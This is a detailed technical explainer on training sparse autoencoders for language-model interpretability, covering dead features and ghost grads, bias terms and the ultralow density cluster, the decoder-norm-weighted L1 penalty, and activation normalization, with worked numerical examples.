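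The reason seemed to be that ghost grads scale the combined output of the dead features to half the length of the error, however many features are dead. The dead features share the resulting update, so a feature that is the only dead one can receive an update orders of magnitude larger than it would as one of many. Rajamanoharan saw no reason why the update needed to revive one feature should depend on how many others are dead.

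Multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of features that are dead largely cancels this effect. With this change, ghost grads performed about as well as resampling. This held for models ranging from one layer to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and for autoencoders trained on MLP neurons, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Removing the factor $c$ made little difference, so it was probably unnecessary.

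The test also suggests why Anthropic's bug had helped. Rajamanoharan counted every feature as dead for an initial period ranging from zero to 100,000 steps. With the original loss, results improved steadily as this period got longer, but with the corrected loss its length hardly mattered. Treating every feature as dead spreads the update over all of them, so each one gets a smaller push, and the correction has a similar effect. If Anthropic's January experiments contained the bug, this could partly explain why ghost grads did better than resampling in those experiments but not in DeepMind's.

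Ghost grads could also make training diverge. A feature that counts as dead may still fire on a rare input, and if its score *z* is 10, exp(*z*) is about 22,000. Replacing exp(*z*) with exp(min(*z*, 0)), which never exceeds 1, fixed this. The change doesn't affect the gradient for features that never fire, because their scores are always negative.

In DeepMind's implementation, ghost grads made each update of the autoencoder take 50% longer, while Anthropic reported a doubling. Total training time rose by only about half that percentage, because loading the data also takes time. Turning ghost grads off partway through a run did little harm, which could reduce the added time further. DeepMind kept resampling as its default because neither method was clearly better.

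Joseph Bloom's work on GPT-2 small, an open model with 12 layers, shows how hard it can be to tell whether ghost grads are working. Bloom trained an autoencoder with about 25,000 features on the residual stream at each layer, and at first listed ghost grads among the three changes that had helped most. After he published the autoencoders, someone noticed that his code applied ReLU before the exponential. ReLU turns negative scores into 0, so each dead feature had a ghost activation of 1 and its encoder received no gradient.

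The autoencoders were good anyway. At layer 6 and above, all the features were alive, which Bloom later attributed to having reduced the number of features. In the first layer, 20% were dead. When he tested a correct version, it left fewer dead features.

### What counts as dead

Anthropic twice changed its window for calling a feature dead between October 2023 and April 2024. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which presents artificial data for testing sparse autoencoders, used an even shorter window of 1 million samples and found that some features it counted as dead still fired occasionally.

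Window length matters most for features that fire very rarely. The table gives the probability that a working feature never fires in the window, and so counts as dead, assuming it fires independently on each token.

| Window | Fires once per million tokens | Once per 10 million | Once per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (*SynthSAEBench*) | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 million (ghost grads) | 14% | 82% | 98% |
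| 10 million (April 2024) | less than 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 102.4 million (2023) | close to 0 | less than 0.01% | 36% |

Very rare features were common in 2023. One of the larger autoencoders had a cluster of features that fired on about one token in 10 million. Nearly all of these would count as alive in the 2023 window, but most would count as dead in the ghost grads window. The same autoencoder could appear to have few dead features or many, depending on the window.

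A small sample can also make live features look dead. Another researcher evaluated Bloom's autoencoder for layer 1 and found 54% of its features alive, whereas Bloom had reported 83%. Bloom replied that a batch of 8,192 tokens was far too small to identify dead features, because many features fire on fewer than one token in a thousand.

### Dropping both methods

In April 2024, Anthropic published a recipe that used neither resampling nor ghost grads. Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, and adding either method back did not lower the loss. Anthropic had also changed how long a feature must stay inactive to count as dead. The April window is shorter than the 2023 one and so counts more features as dead, which means the change can't explain the improvement over 2023. But the April window is longer than the ghost grads window. If Anthropic used that window for its January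 figure of more than 50% dead features, the change in definition could account for a small part of the drop since then.

The April recipe also removed the way dead features could revive by accident in 2023. The encoder no longer subtracts the decoder's bias, so a feature's score depends only on the input and the feature's own weights and bias. If the feature is inactive on every input, its weights and bias receive no gradient. The low count of dead features must therefore mean that few ever died.

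Anthropic did not test which of its changes kept features from dying. One plausible explanation is the new schedule, which raises λ from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training, so that training has some time to move features toward useful directions before the full penalty applies. Another is the new encoder initialization, which starts each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder column.

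Some outside evidence supports both. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders at OpenAI and found that up to 90% of features died without preventive measures. Most of the improvement came from using the same kind of encoder initialization and adding a loss similar to ghost grads. With both, only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest autoencoder were dead.

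They also trained L1 autoencoders on GPT-4 for comparison, replacing resampling with a gradual increase in λ and adopting Anthropic's new form of the penalty. They reported that these autoencoders generally had few dead features, no more than the TopK ones. This supports Anthropic's claim that an L1 autoencoder can work without a revival method, although it doesn't isolate the effect of increasing λ gradually.

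Gao and colleagues used an extra loss that applies the idea behind ghost grads with much less compute. It reconstructs the error using only the dead features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them. It also reuses the encoder's calculations from the main reconstruction, so it adds only about 10% to the compute. Its weight in the total loss is typically 1/32.

Anthropic's April result covered autoencoders with up to a few million features. Dead features returned as a serious problem in the larger autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic's January 2025 recipe again included a loss term for them. Other teams still rely on such terms. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports what happened without the extra loss in training on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. With a standard encoder, 54% to 69% of the features were dead after 50 million tokens, depending on the layer.

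## The bias terms and the features that almost never fire

The 2023 recipe also left many features nearly dead, firing only a few hundred times during training. These features were the majority in the widest autoencoders. Anthropic later concluded that the L1 penalty was killing them, and that one of the autoencoder's bias terms explained why they had come to look alike.

### What each bias does

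The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained has two learned bias vectors:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ contains one number per feature, which sets that feature's threshold. A feature with a bias of −3 is on only when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 3. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) gives an argument for having such a bias. If the inputs average zero, every hidden unit's weighted sum also averages zero. Without a bias, a unit whose weighted sums follow a bell curve would be on for half of all inputs. A bias of minus three standard deviations cuts that to about 0.13%.

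The vector $\mathbf{b}_d$ contains one number per neuron. The autoencoder subtracts it from the input and adds it back to the output, so the features only have to represent how an activation vector differs from a typical one. The MLP activations in the one-layer model come out of a ReLU and are never negative, so any neuron that ever fires has a positive average activation.

Bricken and colleagues added a learned bias vector at both the autoencoder's input and its output after experiments on artificial data in which a constant vector was added to every input. In those experiments, total information and error "bounced" at the true number of features only once this bias was in place. They put the change first in a list sorted roughly by importance, ahead of untied weights and resampling.

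Suppose every input contains the same offset, a vector of length 10. Without an output bias, the autoencoder needs a feature that points along this vector and fires on every token. At λ = 2, the best activation for that feature is 9, which adds a penalty of 18 and leaves a squared error of 1. An output bias can reproduce the vector exactly, and the L1 penalty doesn't apply to it. The case for a bias at the input is weaker, because the encoder bias can already cancel a constant shift in a feature's score. Bricken and colleagues don't report results with only the input bias or only the output bias.

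Biases may matter less on other data. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), adding a bias made no statistically significant difference to reconstruction, sparsity or recovery of the true features in most of the models tested. The exception was a model with a more powerful encoder, which recovered the features better without a bias but used more of them at once.

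Bricken and colleagues started $\mathbf{b}_d$ at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. Outliers affect it less than they affect the mean. Simon and colleagues compared starting at the geometric median with starting at the mean on 19 models, and on 15 of them the choice did not matter. On the other four, which were vision models and text encoders, a few tokens with extreme activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. On three of these four, starting at the mean left more features dead before training than starting at the geometric median did, and sometimes more than no centering at all. Starting at the geometric median left at most 2.3% of features dead on any of the four.

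### Why the subtraction adds no expressive power

Subtracting $\mathbf{b}_d$ before encoding doesn't let the autoencoder compute anything new. Multiplying out the encoder's formula gives

$$W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e = W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}'_e, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_e = \mathbf{b}_e - W_e\mathbf{b}_d$$

An autoencoder that omits the subtraction and uses encoder bias $\mathbf{b}'_e$ therefore has the same feature activations, reconstruction and loss on every input. Adding $W_e\mathbf{b}_d$ to $\mathbf{b}'_e$ reverses the conversion.

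For example, a feature might have encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −1, with $\mathbf{b}_d$ equal to (1, 2). For the input (3, 5), subtracting $\mathbf{b}_d$ leaves (2, 3), and the score is 1.2 + 2.4 − 1 = 2.6. Without the subtraction, a bias of −1 − 2.2 = −3.2 gives the same score, 1.8 + 4 − 3.2 = 2.6.

Google DeepMind used this equivalence in *Gemma Scope* (2024), its collection of open autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. It trained them with the subtraction and then folded the vector into the encoder bias, so users don't have to subtract anything.

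The subtraction can therefore make a difference only through the path that training takes. One effect is that updates to $\mathbf{b}_d$ shift every feature's score, which is how dead features could revive by accident in 2023. The subtraction also changes the gradients of the encoder weights. If $\delta_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to feature $i$'s score, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_{e,i}} = \delta_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{e,ij}} = \delta_i\,(x_j - b_{d,j})$$

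Without the subtraction, the last factor would be just $x_j$. This small difference is central to Anthropic's explanation of the rarest features.

### The ultralow density cluster

When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each feature fired, many of the histograms had two peaks. In one of the larger autoencoders, the peaks were at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the features near the first peak were interpretable, but almost none near the second were. The researchers called the second group the ultralow density cluster and considered it an artifact of training the autoencoder, not a property of the language model.

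A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens fires about 820 times in 8.2 billion tokens, or once every 1,200 training steps, which is frequent enough to avoid resampling.

In runs with many features and a high λ, the two groups overlapped in the histogram. Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by also plotting each feature's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. For useful features, this dot product was close to 1, as expected if the encoder detects the same direction that the decoder adds. In the rare cluster, the values spread widely around 0, so the direction that made a feature fire was largely unrelated to the direction it added to the reconstruction.

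By February 2024, Anthropic was describing the cluster of features that almost never fire as a barrier to scaling. In very wide autoencoders, most features ended up in this cluster and took up most of the capacity.

Nanda found a similar cluster in his replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, where about 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. They contributed very little: without them, loss recovered fell only from 92% to 91%. When he compared their weights, he found that they were nearly all the same feature on the encoder side:

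- For 97.5% of them, the encoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average encoder vector.
- On one input that was extreme in this direction, 95% of them fired together.
- A second autoencoder, trained from a different random seed, had a cluster with almost the same average direction. The cosine similarity between the two averages was 0.96.
- The decoder columns, by contrast, pointed all over the place.

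The agreement between seeds surprised Nanda most, because it suggested that the direction reflected something about the language model. He couldn't work out what. The texts that scored highest had no clear pattern, and the direction matched neither the average activation nor any small set of neurons. He then trained a new autoencoder whose weights he kept perpendicular to the shared direction. It also developed a cluster of rare features, which shared a different direction.

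### Anthropic's explanation

In its February 2024 update, Anthropic offered what it called a potential account of this behavior:

1. Some features never find a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a feature fires, the gradient pushes its score down.
2. These pushes drive the feature's weights on most neurons toward zero.
3. Some neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset. After the autoencoder subtracts $\mathbf{b}_d$, the encoder receives a nearly constant, nonzero value from each of them.
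4. A weight multiplied by a constant input acts as a bias. Each push therefore lowers the feature's real bias and also changes its weights on these neurons, so that they lower the score further.
5. The constants are the same for every feature, so the pushes turn all the failing features toward the same encoder direction.

To see how strong the second bias can be, suppose 50 weakly active neurons each give the encoder a constant input of −0.2. With plain gradient descent, a step that lowers the real bias by 0.001 raises each of the 50 weights by 0.0002. Together, these weight changes lower the score by another 0.002, twice as much as the bias change does. The effect can be larger with Adam, which moves all weights by roughly the same amount when their gradients keep the same sign. If each weight rises by 0.001, the score falls by 0.01, ten times as much as it does from lowering the bias by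 0.001.

This account explains why the direction is the same across seeds, since the language model and its data determine which neurons are weakly active. It also fits the scattered decoder columns, because these features never learned to represent anything. Anthropic found that almost every other feature has similar weights on the weakly active neurons. The rare features differ in having almost no weight on the other neurons.

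On this account, the pre-encoder bias explains why the rare features look alike but does not cause them to die, which Anthropic attributed to the L1 penalty.

A reader commenting on Nanda's post suggested a similar explanation that doesn't depend on the pre-encoder bias, in which the rare features are dying but haven't finished. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so it dies more slowly as it becomes rarer. The best encoder direction for a feature that should never fire is one that puts almost all the data on the "off" side of its threshold, and every dying feature would drift toward the same one. There could be several such directions, which would explain why a new one appeared when Nanda blocked the first. Anthropic's account explains that result less well, because if the shared direction comes from the constant inputs, weights perpendicular to it should get little or no extra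 bias from those inputs.

Other evidence is mixed. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training made more of the rare features stop firing, as both accounts would predict. In Nanda's autoencoder, however, the rare features fired more often late in training. Their rates began to rise from below one firing per 100,000 tokens after about 1.6 billion tokens of training, and by 2 billion most fired between three and ten times per 100,000. Features that are only dying should keep firing less often. Nanda's cluster also fired hundreds of times as often as the one in Anthropic's histogram, and a bug had left the length of his decoder columns unconstrained, so the two clusters may not have exactly the same cause.

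Nanda later trained on the MLP output of a two-layer model and got some truly dead features but few ultra-rare ones. This fits Anthropic's account, because an MLP output mixes all the neurons together and has no weakly active neurons for the encoder to use. But he had changed both the language model and the place where he took the activations, so either change could explain the result.

### Removing the subtraction

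The most direct test would be to train autoencoders without the subtraction and see whether the rare features still share a direction. Rajamanoharan trained such autoencoders for DeepMind's *Progress Update #1*, while replicating the improvements Anthropic had listed in February 2024, but he reported only how well they performed.

The effect of removing the subtraction depended on beta1, the fraction of the running average of past gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps at each step. Removing it made performance slightly worse when beta1 was 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 100 steps, but made little difference when beta1 was 0, which uses only the current gradient.

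Rajamanoharan wasn't surprised that the effect depended on the optimizer, since the two versions can represent exactly the same autoencoders. He never found a setting in which removing the subtraction helped, so DeepMind kept the subtraction. Anthropic reported in its March update that setting beta1 to 0 instead of 0.99 no longer made a difference in its setup.

In its April 2024 recipe, Anthropic stopped subtracting $\mathbf{b}_d$ from the encoder's input. The encoder now computes $\text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e)$, and both biases start at zero, whereas $\mathbf{b}_d$ had previously started at the geometric median. The team published no comparison with and without the subtraction, and wrote that it hadn't "ablated every decision". Anthropic didn't say why it made this change. It said it welcomed changes that simplified training at roughly equal loss, and this may have been one,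 since $\mathbf{b}_e$ can absorb the subtraction.

The April results limit how large the ultralow density cluster could still be. Fewer than 1% of features stayed silent for 10 million tokens, and a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of staying silent that long. Such features therefore made up at most about 2.7% of the total, down from most of the features in a very wide autoencoder. This limit doesn't apply to features that fire once per million tokens, because nearly all of them would count as alive. The results also don't show that removing the subtraction helped, because Anthropic changed the penalty, the initialization and the schedule in the same recipe.

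Other teams continued to center their inputs. Gao and colleagues started their pre-encoder bias at the geometric median, following the 2023 paper, while *Gemma Scope* started it at zero. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, also subtract a learned vector, but they keep activations sparse by adjusting each feature's encoder bias during training to control how often the feature fires, instead of using an L1 penalty. In January 2025, Anthropic also began to set encoder biases from the data, though only at the start of training.

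## From unit-length decoder columns to a penalty weighted by decoder norm

Anthropic believed the most important change in its April 2024 recipe was to stop fixing the decoder columns at length one and instead weight the L1 penalty by their length. Both approaches prevent the autoencoder from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking its feature activations and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate.

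### The scaling loophole

Suppose a feature has the decoder column (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and an activation of 5. It adds (3, 4) to the reconstruction, and at λ = 2 its penalty is 10. If the feature's encoder weights and bias are divided by ten and its decoder column is multiplied by ten, the activation falls to 0.5 and the column becomes (6, 8). The feature still adds (3, 4), but its penalty is now 1. Rescaling by another factor of ten reduces the penalty to 0.1, and repeating this brings it arbitrarily close to zero.

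This rescaling works on every token because ReLU(*z*/10) always equals ReLU(*z*)/10. It also leaves the L0 unchanged, since the same features are active. Training could therefore make the penalty negligible without switching off any features, and the penalty would no longer push the autoencoder to be sparse.

Gradient descent leads straight toward this loophole. Take the input (3, 4), which is exactly 5 times the column (0.6, 0.8). At λ = 2, the best activation is 4, because shrinkage takes off 1. The reconstruction is then (2.4, 3.2), which leaves an error $\mathbf{r}$ of (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the squared error with respect to the column is

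$$-2f\,\mathbf{r} = -2 \times 4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-4.8, -6.4)$$

Gradient descent moves the column the opposite way, which makes it longer without changing its direction. In general, once a feature's encoder weights and bias have settled, the average pull toward a longer column is λ times the feature's average activation.

The same problem arose earlier in classical sparse coding, where researchers usually limit each column to a length of at most one. An upper limit is enough because the sparsity penalty always pushes columns to grow longer. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) describes this limit as key to learning good columns and keeping more of the hidden units in use.

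### Unit-length columns and the Adam optimizer

Bricken and colleagues first enforced the constraint by resetting every decoder column to length one after each training step. This stops the autoencoder from lowering the L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening the columns to compensate, but it interferes with the Adam optimizer. Adam computes each weight's update by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, then multiplying the result by the learning rate.

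Resetting the column's length undoes the lengthening at every step, so the gradient keeps pushing toward a longer column. This push enters both of Adam's averages. It inflates the average of the squared gradients, which makes the useful part of each step smaller. It can also turn the column, because Adam rescales each weight's update separately.

In the example above, the column already points in the right direction, and plain gradient descent would only lengthen it. But Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, even though their gradients differ. With an exaggerated learning rate of 0.01, the column becomes (0.61, 0.81). Resetting its length to 1 gives about (0.602, 0.799), so the column has turned slightly away from the correct direction.

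Bricken and colleagues therefore removed the part of the gradient that is parallel to the column before passing it to Adam. For a column $\mathbf{d}$ of length one and a gradient $\mathbf{g}$, what remains is

$$\mathbf{g}_\perp = \mathbf{g} - (\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

In the example, $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is −8 and no gradient remains, so the column does not move. The team reported a "small but real reduction in total loss" from this change but gave no figure.

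The reset is still needed with the projection. Adam's rescaling can turn a perpendicular gradient into a step that slightly changes the column's length, and even a perpendicular step makes a unit-length column slightly longer. In *Training SAEs*, a practical guide last updated in November 2025, Stevens recommends both operations and gives a few lines of code for each. He favors TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty to exploit. His other reason for keeping the columns equal in length is that it makes the activations of different features comparable.

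Another option is to let the stored columns have any length but divide each one by its length before using it. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) does this in L1 autoencoders trained on the query vectors of attention heads. The length of a stored column then has no effect on the loss, so the gradient has no part parallel to the column to remove.

### Weighting the penalty by column length

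Anthropic's April 2024 loss drops the constraint and multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

The product $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ is the length of the vector that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction. Rescaling the feature doesn't change that vector, so it can't change the penalty either:

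| Activation | Decoder column | Added to the reconstruction | Plain penalty, λ = 2 | Weighted penalty, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | (6, 8) | (3, 4) | 1 | 10 |
| 0.05 | (60, 80) | (3, 4) | 0.1 | 10 |

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) call this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty. In the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues use "feature activation" to mean $f_i$ multiplied by the norm of its decoder column. The activations they report are therefore scaled the same way as those of an autoencoder with unit-length columns.

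The new penalty also sends a gradient to the decoder, which the plain one does not. The length of a column is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so its derivative with respect to entry $d_{ij}$ is $d_{ij}/\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$. The penalty therefore contributes

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i}\Big(\lambda f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\Big) = \lambda f_i\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2}$$

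This gradient points along the column and has size $\lambda f_i$, however long the column is, so descent on it shortens the column. In the example with an activation of 4, it equals 2 × 4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.8, 6.4), which exactly cancels the gradient of (−4.8, −6.4) from the squared error. Training therefore no longer pushes the column to grow, and its length doesn't have to be fixed.

### Converting a trained autoencoder

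After training, Anthropic converts each autoencoder into one with unit-length columns, which simplifies its analysis code. For each feature, the conversion is

$$\mathbf{w}_i' = \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\,\mathbf{w}_i, \qquad b_{e,i}' = \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\,b_{e,i}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i' = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2}$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the feature's encoder direction. The decoder's bias stays the same.

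For example, a feature with encoder weights (0.08, 0.09), a bias of −0.1 and the decoder column (6, 8) has an activation of 0.24 + 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.5 on the input (3, 4). The column has length 10, so the converted feature has weights (0.8, 0.9), a bias of −1 and the column (0.6, 0.8). Its activation is 2.4 + 3.6 − 1 = 5. Both versions add (3, 4) to the reconstruction, and both have a weighted penalty of 10 at λ = 2.

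In general, multiplying a score by a positive number multiplies its ReLU by the same number, so the new activation is $f_i' = \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2 f_i$. The product $f_i'\mathbf{d}_i'$ equals $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, so the reconstruction is unchanged. The new column has length one, so the plain and weighted penalties are equal after the conversion, and both equal the weighted penalty before it.

It follows that the two formulations have the same optima. Every autoencoder trained with the weighted penalty has a unit-length counterpart with the same loss. Every unit-length autoencoder is also a valid solution under the weighted penalty, again with the same loss. For a given λ and dataset, neither formulation can reach a lower minimum than the other. (A column of length zero has no unit-length version, but a feature with such a column adds nothing and can be switched off.)

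Any advantage of the weighted penalty must therefore come from how training proceeds. Anthropic didn't explain why the change helped. One reason may be that the decoder columns are no longer rescaled after each step, so Adam's moving averages match the loss it is minimizing. But the gradient projection had already fixed much of that mismatch, and the projection's benefit was small.

Another possible explanation is that short columns turn faster. Adam moves each weight by up to roughly the learning rate, whatever the weight's size. With 512 inputs and Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.00005, one step can move a column by about 0.0011. That turns a column of length 1 by up to 0.065 degrees and a column of length 0.1 by up to 0.65 degrees. Anthropic started its columns at lengths between 0.05 and 1 and suggested 0.1 for most cases. Feature directions might therefore change quickly early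 in training and more slowly as the columns grow. If this is the main benefit, a higher learning rate early in training might have much the same effect with unit-length columns.

### What an isolated test would look like

Anthropic published no comparison in which only the penalty and the constraint changed. The two losses are on the same scale, so researchers could compare the training losses directly at the same λ, without the usual plot of error against L0.

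The two versions could start out as the same autoencoder. Suppose the free version starts with encoder and decoder vectors of length 0.1, pointing in the same direction. The conversion formulas then give the unit-length version decoder columns of length 1 and encoder vectors of length 0.01. Both versions compute the same reconstruction and have the same loss before the first step, so any later difference comes from the parameterization. If the unit-length version started with both encoder and decoder vectors at length 1, its initial reconstruction would be very different, and the effect of that difference would be mixed with the effect of the constraint.

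A convincing version would include at least these runs, on the same data and with several random seeds:

- unit-length columns with the plain penalty, resetting the length after each step
- the same, with the gradient projection added
- free columns with the weighted penalty, starting at length 0.1
- free columns with the weighted penalty, starting at length one

Each version needs its own search for the best learning rate, since column length affects how quickly features change direction. The runs should also cover large numbers of features, where Anthropic's 2023 setup frequently ran into trouble. A consistent drop in loss of at least 1% would be a reasonable threshold, since Anthropic was generally excited by changes of that size. Counts of dead and nearly identical features would show whether the penalty helps with the other problems of the 2023 setup.

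Repeating the comparison with the 2023 initialization and without the gradual increase in λ would also be useful, because the weighted penalty might matter a great deal in the old recipe and very little once the other April changes are in place. Anthropic's statement that it was the most important change doesn't show whether its effect depends on the others.

### Google DeepMind's experience with Gated autoencoders

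The closest thing to such a test comes from a different design, the Gated autoencoder, which computes whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in April 2024 in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. This original version kept every decoder column at exactly length one and used a plain L1 penalty.

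Rajamanoharan later wrote in an online comment that the team had replaced that penalty with Anthropic's, which made both the length constraint and resampling unnecessary. In plots of accuracy against sparsity, however, the new penalty seemed to do marginally worse than the original loss with resampling. Rajamanoharan thought the change might still be worth making because it simplified training.

According to the comment, the comparison holds only if both versions include the other improvements from the April update, such as the encoder initialization and the gradual increase in λ. With those in both versions, the weighted penalty gave no better trade-off. A team that adopted the whole April recipe at once could therefore see a large improvement and credit the penalty with gains that came from the other changes.

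Combining the two methods also required a change to the Gated loss. That loss has an extra term that reconstructs the input from the scores that determine whether features are on. In the original version, this term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradient doesn't reach the decoder's weights. Rajamanoharan found that the decoder should be either frozen in both the extra term and the sparsity penalty or trainable in both. The two options worked about equally well, and both were definitely better than freezing it in only one.

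The column gradients may explain this. The weighted penalty shortens columns, and the squared error on the same activations normally balances it by lengthening them. Freezing the decoder in the extra reconstruction term but not in the penalty removes this balancing gradient, while the penalty still shortens the columns.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two losses more fully on Gemma 2 9B. They trained Gated autoencoders with about 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens, using either the original loss with resampling or the weighted penalty without it. In both cases, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raised λ gradually over the first 10,000 steps. The two losses gave a similar trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

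The difference was in the number of dead features. With the original loss, around 40% of features at layer 20 fired on fewer than one token in 10 million, despite resampling. With the weighted penalty, the DeepMind team no longer needed resampling to avoid dead features. Both versions used the new initialization and gradually increased λ. If the result carries over to ordinary autoencoders, those two changes can't fully explain why Anthropic's April recipe produced few dead features, and the weighted penalty is plausibly part of the explanation. But the team had also unfrozen the decoder in the extra loss term and started the columns at length 0.1, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

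*Jumping Ahead* mainly introduces JumpReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty on the number of active features. Rescaling a feature and its threshold doesn't change that number, so the autoencoder can't lower the penalty that way. The team nevertheless kept the decoder columns at unit length in its main experiments. It later found that removing this constraint didn't change the curves of accuracy against sparsity, though it hadn't fully explored the consequences. Freeing the columns therefore doesn't always help by itself. The result might be different with an L1 penalty, because the constraint then also prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by rescaling.

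### Use in training libraries

The weighted penalty soon became a setting in open-source software. An earlier version of *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the tutorial for the SAELens library, includes a sample run that turns off the length constraint and scales the sparsity penalty by the decoder norm. It also uses several April settings, including the default λ and its gradual increase.

The library still offers standard L1 autoencoders. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a later version of the tutorial, calls them a good starting point but labels them a legacy architecture, and recommends JumpReLU or BatchTopK for better performance. (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features across a batch.) The sample configuration for L1 training no longer contains either of the two settings for column length.

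Weighting by decoder norm is useful even without an L1 penalty. Another training library, documented in OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models*, by default multiplies each feature's score by its decoder norm before applying the activation function, then undoes the scaling afterwards. This can change which features are active with TopK, but not with ReLU, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a score's sign. Suppose TopK can keep only one of two features, where the first has a score of 3 and a decoder column of length 1, and the second has a score of 1 and a column of length 5. Ordinary TopK keeps the first. The weighted version keeps the second, because it adds a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction, while the first would add one of length 3.

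Anthropic also kept the weighting when it replaced the L1 penalty with a tanh penalty in January 2025. The tanh penalty applies to each feature's activation multiplied by its column length, and the new loss term for inactive features also multiplies each feature's contribution by its column length. The January update repeats the April formulas for converting to unit-length columns, but these are incomplete for JumpReLU because each feature's threshold must also be multiplied by its column length. Otherwise, the conversion changes which inputs exceed the threshold.

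## Normalization, initialization and the training schedule

Weighting the penalty by column length stops λ from depending on how an autoencoder scales its features, but λ still depends on the scale of the data. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe standardized that scale and changed the starting weights and how λ and the learning rate vary during training.

### Why λ needs a fixed scale

If every activation vector is multiplied by a constant $c$, λ must also be multiplied by $c$ to keep the same effect, as the conversion of the 2023 coefficient showed. The same λ therefore has a weaker effect on longer vectors.

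For example, if a single feature's column has length one and points exactly along the input, the feature's best activation is the input's length minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. At λ = 5, the reconstruction is 2.5% too short for an input of length 100 and 25% too short for an input of length 10, and the feature stays off for an input of length 2.

*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a post about training on all the layers of GPT-2 at once, reports that the vectors had different average lengths in different layers, and that LLaMA-2 and Gemma showed similar differences. When every layer used the same λ, both the L1 and the L0 varied widely from layer to layer. The sum of activations tended to be larger where the inputs were longer, although a straight line fitted the data poorly. As a remedy, the post proposes a new architecture that keeps activations between 0 and 1, which took longer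 to train and had slightly higher reconstruction errors.

In the April recipe, Anthropic multiplies each dataset by a constant so that its vectors have an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in a vector. This doesn't change the architecture. The team said its goal was to make values of λ comparable across language models of different sizes.

Scaling activation vectors to length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, keeps the effect of λ the same across models only if the number of active features grows in proportion to $n$. If $k$ equally strong and nearly perpendicular features make up such a vector, each has a strength of about $\sqrt{n/k}$. When a model has four times as many dimensions and four times as many active features, their strength stays the same, and so does the effect of λ. If the number of active features doesn't change, each is twice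 as strong, and the penalty removes half as large a fraction of its strength.

The Claude 3 Sonnet paper describes the scaling slightly differently, with the average *squared* length equal to the dimension, and notes that its λ of 5 is meaningful only given this normalization. The two rules agree when all vectors have the same length. If lengths vary by 20% around their average, the scales differ by only about 2%, but outliers can make the difference much larger. If one vector in 1,000 is 50 times as long as the rest, the rule for squared lengths makes all the data 44% smaller than the April rule does, so λ = 5 has the same effect as λ = 8.9 under the April rule. The paper refers readers to the April update for details, so its wording may just be a loose description of the same rule.

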